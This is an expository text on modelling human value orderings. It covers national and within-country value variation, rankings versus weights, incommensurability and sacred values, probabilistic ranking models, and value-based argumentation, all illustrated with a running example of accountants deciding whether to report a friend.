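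Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who map national values with the World Values Survey, argued in 2010 that differences between countries are much larger than those within them. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013) reply in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* that this doesn't hold for Schwartz's values in Europe, where national averages are much closer together than two standard deviations of the individual scores. The two sides used different value dimensions, and European countries are fairly similar, so the reply doesn't settle the question worldwide. For Schwartz's values, however, the evidence from Fischer and Schwartz also favours large overlap between countries.

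### Culture as more than an average

Schwartz thinks culture matters even when individuals' answers differ only slightly, because it belongs to a society and appears in institutions, laws and everyday practices as well as in what people say they value. *Causes of Culture* (Schwartz, 2009) studies one cultural orientation, *embeddedness*, the expectation that people find meaning through their group and avoid disrupting it. More embedded countries tend to have larger households, more corruption in business and less equality for women. Each of these correlations is stronger than 0.50 across at least 72 countries and remains significant after adjusting for national wealth.

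A country's institutions can change how people act without changing their priorities. If Ada moved to a country where whistleblowers have no legal protection, she might stop reporting friends while caring about fairness as much as before. Lowering her fairness weight to account for her silence would misrepresent her priorities. It would be better to model the legal risk as a separate deterrent to reporting.

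This makes culture worth modelling but leaves open how to measure it. Schwartz measures embeddedness by averaging people's ratings of 15 values, such as obedience and respect for tradition. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, object that an average represents a group only if its members have broadly similar profiles. In Schwartz's own circular model of values, people who care most about values on opposite sides of the circle have opposing priorities, which implies that the members of a group often don't have similar profiles.

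Averaging the accountants' weights erases their priorities. Ada, Ben and Cleo each give one value a weight of 0.60, but their average weights are exactly one third for each value. The rankings of any two of them correlate at −0.5. With equal weights, the private warning scores highest (0.667, against 0.5 for silence and 0.467 for reporting), so a model using the average weights predicts that everyone warns the friend, even though Ada would report.

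Witte and colleagues propose the *distribution approach*, which describes a culture by how many of its members hold each kind of value ordering. It starts with ten ideal orderings, each with a different one of Schwartz's ten values at the top and the rest ranked by their distance from it on his circle of values. For example, someone who puts stimulation first should rank its neighbours, hedonism and self-direction, joint second. Achievement and universalism come next, then power and benevolence, with tradition, conformity and security at the bottom.

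The researcher correlates each person's ordering of values with ten ideal orderings and assigns the person to a type only if at least one correlation reaches 0.50. Everyone else goes into an eleventh, unclassified group. The researcher then compares countries by how common each type is.

The method keeps information that averages lose. If a country had equal numbers of Adas, Bens and Cleos, a model that stored the three types would correctly predict that one third of the population would report. But the ideal orderings depend on the circle being right, and some are almost indistinguishable. The conformity and tradition types correlate at 0.99, so a small change in someone's answers could move them from one type to the other. A modeller should probably merge those two.

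Magun and colleagues derived the types from the data instead. They applied latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people with similar patterns of answers, to 61,299 respondents in 33 European countries. They found six classes, all present in every country, but the proportions were more even in Nordic and Western European countries than in post-Communist and Mediterranean ones. The largest class, with 38% of respondents, had the weakest preferences, so many people seem to resemble Dan, whose weights are close together, more than they resemble Ada.

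### Differences inside countries

If every country contains the same types of people, some other characteristic may predict a person's type better than nationality does. For moral values, the obvious candidate is politics. In American studies of the moral foundations, liberals usually rate care and fairness well above loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives rate all five more evenly. An American average falls between these patterns and may describe neither group well.

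Some of the political gap may come from the questions, since questions about loyalty to one's country give patriots higher loyalty scores than people who stick by their friends. People who choose the same political label can also order their values differently, just as people from the same country can.

Age and occupation matter too. In Schwartz and Bardi's data, students rated stimulation 0.51 higher than teachers did and hedonism 0.41 higher, while teachers rated tradition 0.29 higher. The largest gap between Singapore's teachers and teachers in general was 0.56, so students differ from teachers about as much as Singapore's teachers differ from teachers elsewhere, although on different values. A modeller who compares students in one country with teachers in another could easily mistake the effects of age for those of culture.

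The grounding of values, meaning the examples people attach to them, also varies within countries. Hanel and colleagues found that this variation was mostly larger than the differences between countries. Giving each country its own weights or its own grounding would not capture it.

### Whether national values are converging

The accuracy of a model built on old survey data also depends on how fast values change. The baseline from Schwartz and Bardi uses answers collected between 1988 and 1998. Countries' positions relative to one another seem to change slowly. Schwartz reports that the embeddedness scores of 21 countries correlated at 0.90 with their scores an average of seven years earlier, even though China, Poland and Hungary had gone through major social change. In the World Values Survey, 38 countries' scores on two broad dimensions correlated at 0.91 and 0.94 with their scores about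 nine years earlier.

He also cites evidence of much longer persistence. Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler compared American ethnic groups whose ancestors came from different parts of Europe. Groups valued autonomy less if serfdom had ended more recently in their ancestral country.

But countries can move closer together or further apart even when the correlation is high. Suppose three countries score 1, 2 and 3 for tolerance, and later score 1, 3 and 5. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, yet the gap between the lowest and highest has doubled.

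Differences in values between countries may have changed over time. Palikot and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which found that values emphasising tolerance and self-expression have diverged worldwide, particularly between rich Western countries and the rest, while countries within the same region have grown more alike. Palikot and colleagues don't test this, because they use a single survey wave. It is safest to estimate national averages from the newest wave available and use older waves to measure change, provided the questions have stayed the same.

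### Choosing the level

A country label is most useful for predictions about large groups, and it predicts individuals badly. Suppose a firm has 200 randomly chosen employees in North and 200 in South. Each branch's average weight for loyalty will typically be within about 0.01 of its national average, so the gap of 0.10 between the countries will be obvious. The label is also more informative for the values that differ most between countries, such as conformity and religious values.

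Some researchers group similar countries, as the Moral Machine project did with choices about self-driving cars. Each group then has more data than a single country, but it combines countries that may differ on the value in question.

A national average becomes a stereotype when a model treats it as a person's own ordering and doesn't update it with that person's answers. If an advice system assumed that every Southerner gave loyalty a weight of 0.40, it would be wrong by more than 0.15 for about a third of them. The average works better as a starting point. *Partial pooling* estimates one person's weights from both that person's data and the group's, each counted by its reliability. If a Southerner's own answers suggest 0.20 and are about as reliable a guide to that person as the national average, the combined estimate is 0.30. With four times as many answers still suggesting 0.20, it falls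 to 0.24.

A modeller can easily test whether a label such as country improves predictions by setting aside some people's answers and predicting them with and without the label. If country stops helping once the model includes religion or age, it was probably standing in for them, and the model should use those instead. Sometimes country still helps after they are included, and then the model should keep it.

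The levels also need different data.

| What the model stores | Data it needs | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| One ordering per country | Representative samples, and questions that pass a scalar invariance test | Comparing populations; a first guess about a stranger |
| One ordering per group | Enough people in each group, and questions that work the same way in every group | Comparing groups within a country |
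| A distribution of types | Each person's answers about the whole list of values | Predicting how many people will choose each option |
| One ordering per person | Many answers or choices from that person | Advising that person |

Person-level data are the hardest to get. If one answer measured Ada's weight for loyalty with a typical error of 0.15, she would need to give 25 independent answers to reduce the error to 0.03. Her best option would still be uncertain, because a shift of about that size changes it. Dan needs far less precision, because on his weights the private warning scores 0.645 and reporting scores 0.495. A system could therefore ask everyone a few questions, then ask more only of people whose best option is still uncertain.

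## Choosing a mathematical form for the ordering

If the accountant's firm models each person separately, it still has to choose what to store for each one: a ranking of the three values, a ranking with a rule for applying it, or a set of weights. The form it chooses affects which of the three options the model recommends, even though the options' scores stay the same.

| Person | Ranking alone | Lexical ordering | Weights |
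|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Report or warn | Report | Report |
| Ben | Warn or stay silent | Stay silent | Warn |
| Cleo | Warn | Warn | Warn |
| Dan | Report or warn | Report | Warn |

### Strict rankings

A *strict ranking* places every value above or below every other. It is easy to collect because people only have to say which of two values comes first, not by how much. There are six possible strict rankings of three values and 3,628,800 of ten.

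Ada and Dan rank the values in the same order but weight them differently. Ada's weights favour reporting (0.625 against 0.595 for the warning) and Dan's favour the warning (0.645 against 0.495 for reporting), so their ranking alone doesn't determine the choice.

It does rule out silence, however. Subtracting the options' totals shows when the private warning wins:

- It beats silence by 0.4 × the fairness weight − 0.2 × the loyalty weight + 0.3 × the liberty weight. This is positive for anyone who puts fairness above loyalty.
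- It beats reporting by 0.6 × the loyalty weight + 0.4 × the liberty weight − 0.4 × the fairness weight. This is positive for anyone who puts liberty above fairness.

Ada and Dan put fairness above loyalty, so neither stays silent, whatever their exact weights are. Ben puts liberty above fairness, so he won't report. Cleo puts liberty above fairness and fairness above loyalty, so her ranking is enough to predict that she warns the friend. A firm that only needed advice for people like Cleo could use rankings alone.

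### Ties and unranked pairs

If someone rates fairness and loyalty both 6 out of 7, a modeller who wants a strict ranking has to invent a difference. A *weak ordering* avoids this by allowing ties, which raises the number of possible orderings of three values from 6 to 13.

In a weak ordering, if fairness ties with loyalty and loyalty ties with liberty, then fairness must tie with liberty. This rule can fail when a modeller treats nearly equal weights as tied. Suppose weights tie if they are no more than 0.10 apart. Dan's fairness (0.40) ties with his loyalty (0.35), and his loyalty ties with his liberty (0.25), but his fairness and liberty are 0.15 apart, so no weak ordering fits all three comparisons.

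A *partial order* can leave pairs unranked. An accountant might put fairness and loyalty above liberty but decline to rank fairness against loyalty. Weights that fit this description can favour reporting, the warning or silence, so this partial order doesn't rule out any option.

Unranked options are different from tied ones. If two options are tied, any improvement to one makes it better than the other, but unranked options can stay unranked after a small improvement to one of them.

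A model that leaves options unranked also needs a different rule for choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* contrasts two such rules. *Optimisation* justifies choosing an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative, and sometimes no option is. *Maximisation*, in the economist Amartya Sen's sense, justifies choosing any option that isn't worse than another. An advice system that used maximisation would often have to show the user several options.

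A programmer who treats "unranked" as "not worse" can create a cycle. Hedden and Muñoz give an example in *Dimensions of Value* with three options and three dimensions of value. Option A is better than B on one dimension and unranked against it on the other two. B is related to C in the same way, and C to A. If the program ranks one option above another whenever it is better on one dimension and not worse on any, it will rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Hedden and Muñoz avoid the cycle by requiring the better option to be at least as good on every other dimension, and an option doesn't meet that requirement on a dimension where the two are unranked.

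### Lexical orderings

A lexical ordering ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, so the second value matters only when options tie on the first. Ben's top value is loyalty, on which silence scores 0.9 and the warning 0.7, so under a lexical ordering he stays silent. He would stay silent even if the warning scored 0.89 for loyalty and 1 for both other values. With his weights, he gives the warning, by 0.695 to 0.68, because its higher scores for fairness and liberty make up for its lower score for loyalty.

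The philosopher James Griffin calls this kind of priority *trumping*, in which even the smallest amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also describes a weaker kind, *discontinuity*, in which enough of one value outranks any amount of the other.

When scores are finely graded, exact ties are rare, so the values ranked below the first hardly ever affect the ordering. Treating near-ties as ties gives those values more influence, but it can produce another cycle. Suppose loyalty ranks above liberty, and loyalty scores no more than 0.2 apart count as tied. Three options score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for loyalty and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for liberty. The second option beats the first on liberty and the third beats the second on liberty, but the first beats the third on loyalty.

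A minimum standard is safer. Ben could reject any option that scores below 0.6 for loyalty and then apply his weights to the rest. That would rule out reporting, however fair it was, so he would warn his friend.

For a fixed set of options, a modeller can also find weights that reproduce a lexical ordering. If Ben's loyalty weight rose from 0.60 to 0.63 and the other two shrank in proportion, silence would come first. But no single set of weights works for every possible set of options. If one option is ahead by 0.01 on loyalty and behind by a full point on both other values, the loyalty weight must be above 0.99 for that option to come first. If it is ahead by only 0.001, the weight must be above 0.999.

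### Weights and the scale problem

Weights set how much of one value makes up for a loss in another. Ada gives fairness a weight of 0.60 and loyalty 0.25, so a loss of 0.10 in fairness matters as much to her as a loss of 0.24 in loyalty. Weights can represent how strong a priority is, which rankings can't do. They also make the result depend on the units of the scores, as happened when loyalty was scored from 0 to 10.

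Suppose the firm doubles all the liberty scores, so that reporting gets 0.8, the warning 1.6 and silence 1.0. With Ada's old weights, the total is 0.685 for reporting and 0.715 for the warning, so in the model she warns the friend. To correct for the new scale, the firm would have to halve her liberty weight and then rescale all three weights to add up to 1. Her weights would become about 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08, and she would report again.

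Only the size of the units used for the liberty scores matters. Adding the same number to every option's score would have no effect, because every total would rise by the same amount.

Programmers often standardise scores by giving the worst available option 0 on each value and the best one 1. This also changes Ada's choice, although it looks neutral. The warning now scores 0.5 for fairness, 0.75 for loyalty and 1 for liberty, which totals 0.6375 with her weights. Reporting scores 1 for fairness and 0 for the rest, which totals 0.60, so she chooses the warning. If silence then becomes unavailable, the firm has to standardise the other two options again. Reporting still totals 0.60 but the warning falls to 0.40, so Ada now reports, only because an option she would never choose was removed.

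Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues require all scores to lie in one fixed interval, such as 1 to 7, so the endpoints don't move when the options change. A step from 3 to 4 on safety still may not be comparable to the same step on tradition, so people need to know what the endpoints stand for when they give their weights.

The problem is worse if some scores show only an order. Hedden and Nebel examine this difficulty in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, which considers concepts whose dimensions may be measurable on different types of scale. In the accountant's case, suppose we know only that reporting is fairer than the warning and the warning is fairer than silence. Then the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 represent fairness just as accurately as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. But if the warning scores 0.6 for fairness, its total on Ada's weights is 0.655, which is higher than reporting's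 total.

This matters for the 2025 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, whose scores only have to reproduce a ranking of the options for each value. A modeller who wants meaningful weights needs evidence about the size of the gaps between options as well as their order.

### When trade-offs don't add up

A weighted total also assumes *additive trade-offs*, meaning that how much an extra unit of one value is worth doesn't depend on how well the option serves the others. In their 2026 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adopt the weighted form from earlier work and state it as an assumption. Their more general 2025 definition allows any function that turns an option's scores into an overall ranking.

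An accountant might think that loyalty is admirable only when it doesn't help someone get away with cheating. She prefers the more loyal of two options that both score 0.5 for fairness, but when both score 0.1, she doesn't care which is more loyal. A weighted sum of fairness and loyalty can't represent both preferences, because any weight for loyalty that makes the more loyal option better in the first pair also makes it better in the second.

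The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a different kind of example: a life with more pleasure may be worse if the extra pleasure leaves it unbalanced. One of the two solutions Hedden and Muñoz offer is to count balance as a further dimension. They set the balance score at minus twice the difference between the scores for pleasure and meaning. A life that scores 50 for both therefore has a balance score of 0. If pleasure rises to 100, the balance score falls to −100, so the second life is better in pleasure but worse in balance.

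The other is to give each value diminishing returns by adding up the square roots of the scores. A life that scores 49 for both pleasure and meaning then totals 14, while one that scores 100 and 0 totals 10. Adding up the raw scores would put the second life ahead, by 100 to 98. Taking square roots before applying Ada's weights would also affect her result, putting the warning ahead of reporting by about 0.77 to 0.74, because reporting does so badly on loyalty.

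Diminishing returns would not capture the accountant's view that loyalty can be misplaced, because the square-root totals are still additive. Her model would need either a new value, such as "deserved loyalty", or a term for the interaction between fairness and loyalty. Adding dimensions can make almost any weighted model fit, but it also makes the model hard to prove wrong. It seems reasonable to add one only if it also improves predictions about choices that the modeller didn't use to invent it.

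### Weights that depend on context

People may also weigh values differently in different settings. A model can allow for this by storing a separate set of weights for each person in each context. It then represents *situated priorities*, the orderings people apply in concrete situations, which may change with the topic. (Models of argument do something similar when they give each audience its own ordering.)

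Separate weights for each context take much more data to estimate, since ten contexts need ten times as many numbers for each person. They also give no prediction for an eleventh context. A modeller can reduce both problems by partial pooling across contexts, which means estimating a general set of weights for each person and letting each context move them only as far as the data justify.

A change of context can also alter the grounding rather than the weights. If Ada reports a colleague but only warns her brother, the firm can't tell from her choices alone which changed, because doubling loyalty's weight relative to the other weights has the same effect as doubling every option's loyalty score. The firm would have to ask her separately how disloyal each option is.

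Hedden and Muñoz discuss a parallel case from the philosophy of science, in which simplicity counts for more in judging a theory in physics than one in ecology. They advise looking for a deeper dimension that explains the difference before concluding that the weights really vary, though they accept that the search might fail. A modeller following this advice would check for such a dimension before letting the weights vary in the model.

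### Incommensurability and parity

A weighted total either ranks one option above another or gives them exactly equal scores. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that values such as liberty, equality and loyalty often have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies his argument to AI systems and concludes that there are no correct weights. Replacing the weights with written principles doesn't help, because the system must still decide which principle takes priority in each case.

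Options can serve very different values and still be easy to compare. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in some respect, but the choice isn't hard. Philosophers therefore call options *incommensurable* only when neither is better overall and they aren't equally good.

The main argument that such options exist is the *small-improvement argument*. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks us to imagine a career as a corporate lawyer and a career as a philosopher, neither of which seems better. If they were exactly equal, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make law the better career. It doesn't seem to, so the two careers are not equal.

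Defenders of complete rankings have two main replies. The first is that one career is better, or the two are equal, and we don't know which. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. You may judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not beat the coffee. It is hard to see what you could be missing, since the question is only how they taste to you. Her argument is persuasive for drinks, but people can more easily be wrong about which career is better or which policy is more just.

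The second reply is that "better" is vague, just as "bald" is, and hard choices are its borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the most influential argument for this view, by John Broome, depends on a principle to which critics have found many counterexamples. But the view is simple, because everyone already accepts that some words are vague.

Chang herself thinks the options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being *on a par*. She supports this by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they worked in such different fields that calling them equally creative seems wrong. Now imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang finds it implausible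 that one small step in the series could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics dispute this inference, but the small-improvement argument doesn't depend on it, because that argument shows only that neither option is better and that they aren't equal.

If some options are truly incomparable, a partial order is the natural way to model them. Parity is harder to represent. Chang argues that partial orders leave out one of the attitudes a rational person can have, and that it is unclear how standard utility functions could represent it.

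Wang proposes a closer substitute, which uses several sets of weights and ranks one option above another only when it scores higher on every set. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. Suppose an accountant considers any weights between Ada's and Dan's acceptable. Silence comes last on all of them, so the model excludes it. Reporting wins on Ada's weights and the warning wins on Dan's, so the model leaves those two unranked. If reporting's fairness score rises slightly, from 0.9 to 0.95, reporting still loses on Dan's weights by 0.515 to 0.645, so the two options remain unranked, as the argument requires.

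A simpler method would store only the lowest and highest total for each option, but this loses too much information. The total for reporting ranges from 0.495 to 0.625, and the total for the improved version ranges from 0.515 to 0.655. Because these ranges overlap, comparing them cannot show that the improved version is better, even though it has a higher total under every set of weights. Chang raises a more basic objection in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, where she argues that representing each option's value by an interval is incompatible with parity.

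People who use single weights can reply that they never meant them as moral truths. Wang describes how engineers of self-driving cars combine safety, comfort and progress into one cost function and tune its weights on test scenarios, because a car has to choose a path at every moment. Consistent weights also protect people from a series of swaps that each seem permissible but together leave them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who treats music and law as incommensurable, swaps a musical career for a slightly worse legal one, and then swaps that for a slightly worse musical one. One response is that careers reward commitment, so the reasons for taking up either career are also reasons against constantly switching.

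Several sets of weights seem a better default than one for modelling real people, because the modeller rarely knows anyone's weights exactly. The arithmetic is the same whether the range of weights reflects the modeller's ignorance or the person's own lack of a settled preference, but more data should narrow the range only if the cause is the modeller's ignorance. If Ada still gives inconsistent answers after a hundred questions about reporting friends, the firm should consider that she may have no exact exchange rate between fairness and loyalty.

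### Sacred values and refused trade-offs

People sometimes refuse even to consider a trade-off. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it means to have such a relationship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejects the explanation that companionship trumps money, because that would imply that anyone who takes the money is acting irrationally.

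Psychologists have studied these refusals experimentally. Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock argued in 1997 that a trade-off becomes taboo when people apply the rules of one kind of relationship to another, for example by putting a price on something that friends or family share freely. A *sacred value* is one that people say they would not trade for money or other ordinary goods.

In a 2000 study, Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator choosing between saving a child's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. The longer he thought about it, the worse they thought of him, even when he saved the child. When he was choosing between the lives of two children, they thought better of him for taking longer. People evidently object to weighing a life against money, even when the decision is to save the life.

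Scott Atran, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues found something similar in a political conflict. In a study published in 2007, they asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees and students about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something such as land or the right of return. Among participants who considered the issue sacred, adding a material benefit to the deal increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic concession by the other side reduced both.

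If the rest of the deal stays the same, neither a lexical ordering with the sacred value on top nor a positive weight on money can explain why adding money makes the deal worse. Under the lexical ordering, money would make no difference or would help slightly by breaking a tie. More likely, the rest of the deal changes, because offering money for something sacred is an insult. In that case the offer lowers the deal's score for dignity or for the sacred value itself, and the model's grounding needs to change. This also explains why a symbolic concession helps.

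Weights can also explain many refusals without a lexical ordering. Suppose the firm adds money to Ada's list with a weight of 0.05 and shrinks her other weights in proportion. Reporting then scores about 0.25 higher than silence. A bribe to stay silent can add at most 0.05, because scores can't exceed 1, so she will refuse any bribe. She would also refuse every bribe if fairness were sacred to her.

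To tell the two apart, the firm would need to ask about cases where a tiny loss of fairness brings a very large gain in something else. A strict lexical ordering implies that she would refuse even then, and few people would keep to that in every part of life. Hospitals, for example, have to decide how to spend limited budgets. Tetlock has also found that people often accept a taboo trade-off when it is presented differently, such as money that could save other lives. A minimum standard may therefore describe most sacred values better than a full lexical ordering. But if a person reacts to the offer itself, as in the peace deals, the grounding has to include that reaction.

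### Distributions over rankings

To describe a whole population, a modeller needs to know how common each ordering is. With three values, that means six shares, one for each strict ranking. With ten, there are too many rankings to estimate each share separately, so statisticians use models with only a few parameters.

Many of these models use a measure of how different two rankings are. The *Kendall distance* counts the pairs of values that the two rankings put in opposite orders. If Ada's ordering is fairness, loyalty, liberty and Ben's is loyalty, liberty, fairness, the distance is 2, because they order fairness and loyalty differently, and also fairness and liberty.

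| Pair | Ada puts first | Ben puts first | Opposite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and loyalty | Fairness | Loyalty | Yes |
| Fairness and liberty | Fairness | Liberty | Yes |
| Loyalty and liberty | Loyalty | Loyalty | No |

The distance is 2, out of a maximum of 3. It is also the smallest number of swaps of adjacent values that turns one ranking into the other, since fairness has to move down two places in Ada's ranking.

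Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a closely related measure for options, which they call *discordance*, the share of pairs that two people rank differently. Ada and Dan have a Kendall distance of 0 for values, but they disagree about whether reporting ranks above the warning, so their discordance is one pair in three.

The *Mallows model*, named after the statistician Colin Mallows, assumes that a population has one central ordering and that other orderings become rarer with distance from it. The probability of a ranking $r$ is

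$$P(r) = \frac{\varphi^{\,d(r,\,r_0)}}{Z},$$

where $r_0$ is the central ordering, $d$ is the Kendall distance, and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter $\varphi$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls the spread. Near 0, almost everyone has the central ordering, and at 1 all orderings are equally common.

If Ada's ordering is the centre, one ranking is at distance 0, two are at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3. With $\varphi$ = 0.5, this gives $Z$ = 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.125 = 2.625. Ben's ordering is at distance 2, so its probability is 0.25 / 2.625, or about 9.5%.

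The *Plackett–Luce model*, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, builds a ranking from the top down. Each value has a strength, and its chance of coming first is its share of the total strength. The same rule then picks the second value from those that remain, and so on. Suppose the strengths are 0.5 for fairness, 0.3 for loyalty and 0.2 for liberty, and Ben ranks loyalty first, liberty second and fairness third. Loyalty comes first with probability 0.3, and liberty then comes second with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5). Multiplying the two gives Ben's ordering a probability of about 8.6%.

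| Ordering | Distance from Ada's | Mallows | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, loyalty, liberty (Ada, Dan) | 0 | 38.1% | 30.0% |
| Fairness, liberty, loyalty | 1 | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| Loyalty, fairness, liberty | 1 | 19.0% | 21.4% |
| Loyalty, liberty, fairness (Ben) | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Liberty, fairness, loyalty (Cleo) | 2 | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Liberty, loyalty, fairness | 3 | 4.8% | 7.5% |

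The Mallows model gives Ben's and Cleo's orderings the same probability because they are equally far from the central ordering. Plackett–Luce can give them different probabilities because each value has its own strength. Those strengths describe how often a value ranks highly in the population, so a modeller should not use them as any individual's value weights.

Neither model works well for a population with several distinct camps. Suppose a third of people have Ada's ordering, a third Ben's and a third Cleo's. Each value comes first, second and third equally often, so the best-fitting Plackett–Luce model gives all three values the same strength. It then predicts that half the population has one of the three orderings that nobody has. The usual solution is a mixture model, which estimates the size of each camp along with its own central ordering or strengths.

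Even a mixture of rankings can't distinguish Ada from Dan. A firm that wants to know how many of its staff would report a friend therefore needs a distribution over weights, which takes more data from each person.

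## Reasoning with arguments that different audiences weigh differently

Ben's weights rank the private warning above silence by only 0.015, which is not a reason he could give his manager. *Value-based argumentation* starts from reasons, representing a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. It uses a person's value ordering to decide which attacks succeed. The result is a set of arguments that the person can accept together and use to justify the decision.

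### Arguments and attacks

The method extends a framework that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung's framework leaves out the content of the arguments and records only which ones attack which. It then looks for positions that someone could hold against every objection:

- A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- A set is *admissible* if no member attacks another and the set defends all its members.
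- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that would stop being admissible if it took in any more arguments.

Suppose the accountant hears two arguments. One is that the accountant should report the friend, because everyone should follow the same rules on expenses. The other is that the accountant should stay silent, because friends should stand by each other. The arguments attack each other because the accountant can't do both. There are two preferred extensions, each containing one argument, and Dung's framework provides no basis for choosing between them.

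### Adding values and audiences

Trevor Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, supplies a reason by adding values. He follows the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that the strength of an argument depends on the audience it addresses. A value-based argumentation framework has five parts:

$$\langle AR,\ \text{attacks},\ V,\ \text{val},\ P \rangle.$$

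$AR$ is a finite set of arguments, and "attacks" lists which argument attacks which. $V$ is a set of values, and "val" assigns each argument the one value that accepting it promotes. $P$ is the set of *audiences*, each defined by its value ordering. Ada and Dan share an ordering, so they belong to the same audience.

An attack can now fail, depending on how the audience ranks the two arguments' values. Argument $x$ *defeats* argument $y$ for audience $a$ if $x$ attacks $y$ and $a$ does not prefer $\text{val}(y)$ to $\text{val}(x)$. Ada can admit that reporting her friend is disloyal and still do it, because she ranks fairness above loyalty. If two arguments promote the same value, or the audience has no preference between their values, the attack succeeds as it would in Dung's framework.

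For an audience with a strict ordering, four steps find the accepted arguments:

1. Delete every attack that fails for this audience.
2. Accept every argument that no remaining argument attacks.
3. Reject every argument that an accepted one attacks.
4. Set aside the arguments already settled and repeat steps 2 and 3 until none are left.

The procedure always finishes with exactly one answer if the framework has no cycle of attacks in which every argument promotes the same value. In any other cycle, an argument with a less important value must at some point attack one with a more important value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle.

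### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. To avoid falling into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses some of hers while she is out. There are four arguments about what he did:

| Argument | Claim | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Hal may use Carla's property to save his life | Life | None |
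| Ownership | It is wrong to infringe someone's property rights | Property | Necessity |
| Compensation | If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | Property | Ownership |
| Poverty | Hal could take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, so he need not pay | Life | Compensation |

The legal scholar George Christie added the last argument because he did not want to insist on compensation. One audience ranks life above property, and the other does the reverse.

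| Step | Life first | Property first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that fails | Ownership on Necessity | Poverty on Compensation |
| Accepted at once | Necessity, Poverty | Compensation, Poverty |
| Rejected | Compensation | Ownership |
| Accepted next | Ownership | Necessity |

Both audiences conclude that Hal may take the insulin, but for different reasons, and they disagree about whether he must pay for it. People who put life first think that saving Hal matters more than Carla's rights, while people who put property first think that compensation protects her rights.

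The life-first audience accepts both Ownership and Necessity, which looks inconsistent because one attacks the other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, call an argument like Ownership "ineffective", meaning that nothing has refuted it but the audience doesn't act on it. They think a model should keep such arguments, because people can override a right and still acknowledge it.

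Keeping track of outweighed arguments can also affect a decision. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's road safety example, speed cameras and driver education both save lives, but cameras intrude on privacy. A government that values life above privacy could choose cameras. If it can afford driver education, though, they favour that option because it also respects privacy.

### Agreement that survives different orderings

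An argument is *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, however it orders the values. It is *subjectively acceptable* if at least one audience accepts it, although the term is often used only for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject. An argument that no audience accepts is *indefensible*. In Hal's case, Necessity and Poverty are objectively acceptable, while only some audiences accept Ownership and Compensation.

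Objectively acceptable arguments identify conclusions that people can share without first agreeing on their priorities, and show where persuasion can work. Bench-Capon's *Try To See It My Way* requires the persuader to argue from the listener's ordering of values. Someone who puts life first can persuade a property-first listener that Hal may take the insulin by pointing out that Hal can replace it, even if the speaker doesn't think he has to.

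A system could avoid measuring anyone's priorities by relying only on objectively acceptable arguments, but many disputes have none that settle the question. Suppose the accountant's case has one argument for each option. Reporting promotes fairness, silence promotes loyalty, the warning promotes liberty, and each argument attacks the other two. Each person will accept the argument that promotes their top value, so no argument is acceptable to everyone. More generally, an argument under attack can be objectively acceptable only if there are fewer values than arguments, because otherwise some audience could rank the attacker's value above all the others.

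Audiences that have ranked only some of their values can still have room to agree. In *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2005) say that two such audiences have "grounds for agreement" on an argument if each could complete its ranking so that it accepts the argument, or if neither could. The completed rankings don't have to match.

Objective acceptability also depends on which arguments have been raised. Suppose someone objects that Hal is endangering Carla's life. This objection promotes life and attacks Necessity. Compensation attacks the objection, since Carla is safe if Hal properly compensates her. For the life-first audience, Poverty defeats Compensation, so the objection stands and defeats Necessity. Only people who rank property above life now accept Necessity, the argument for saving Hal's life.

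The fact that Carla has plenty of insulin can restore the agreement, because it means Hal isn't endangering her. Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank first, since otherwise people could reject evidence because they disliked its implications. Every such audience then accepts Necessity again. If people dispute how much insulin Carla has, the two factual claims attack each other, and a determined critic can choose whichever claim supports rejecting the argument. Bench-Capon therefore recommends settling the facts before trying to persuade anyone about the values.

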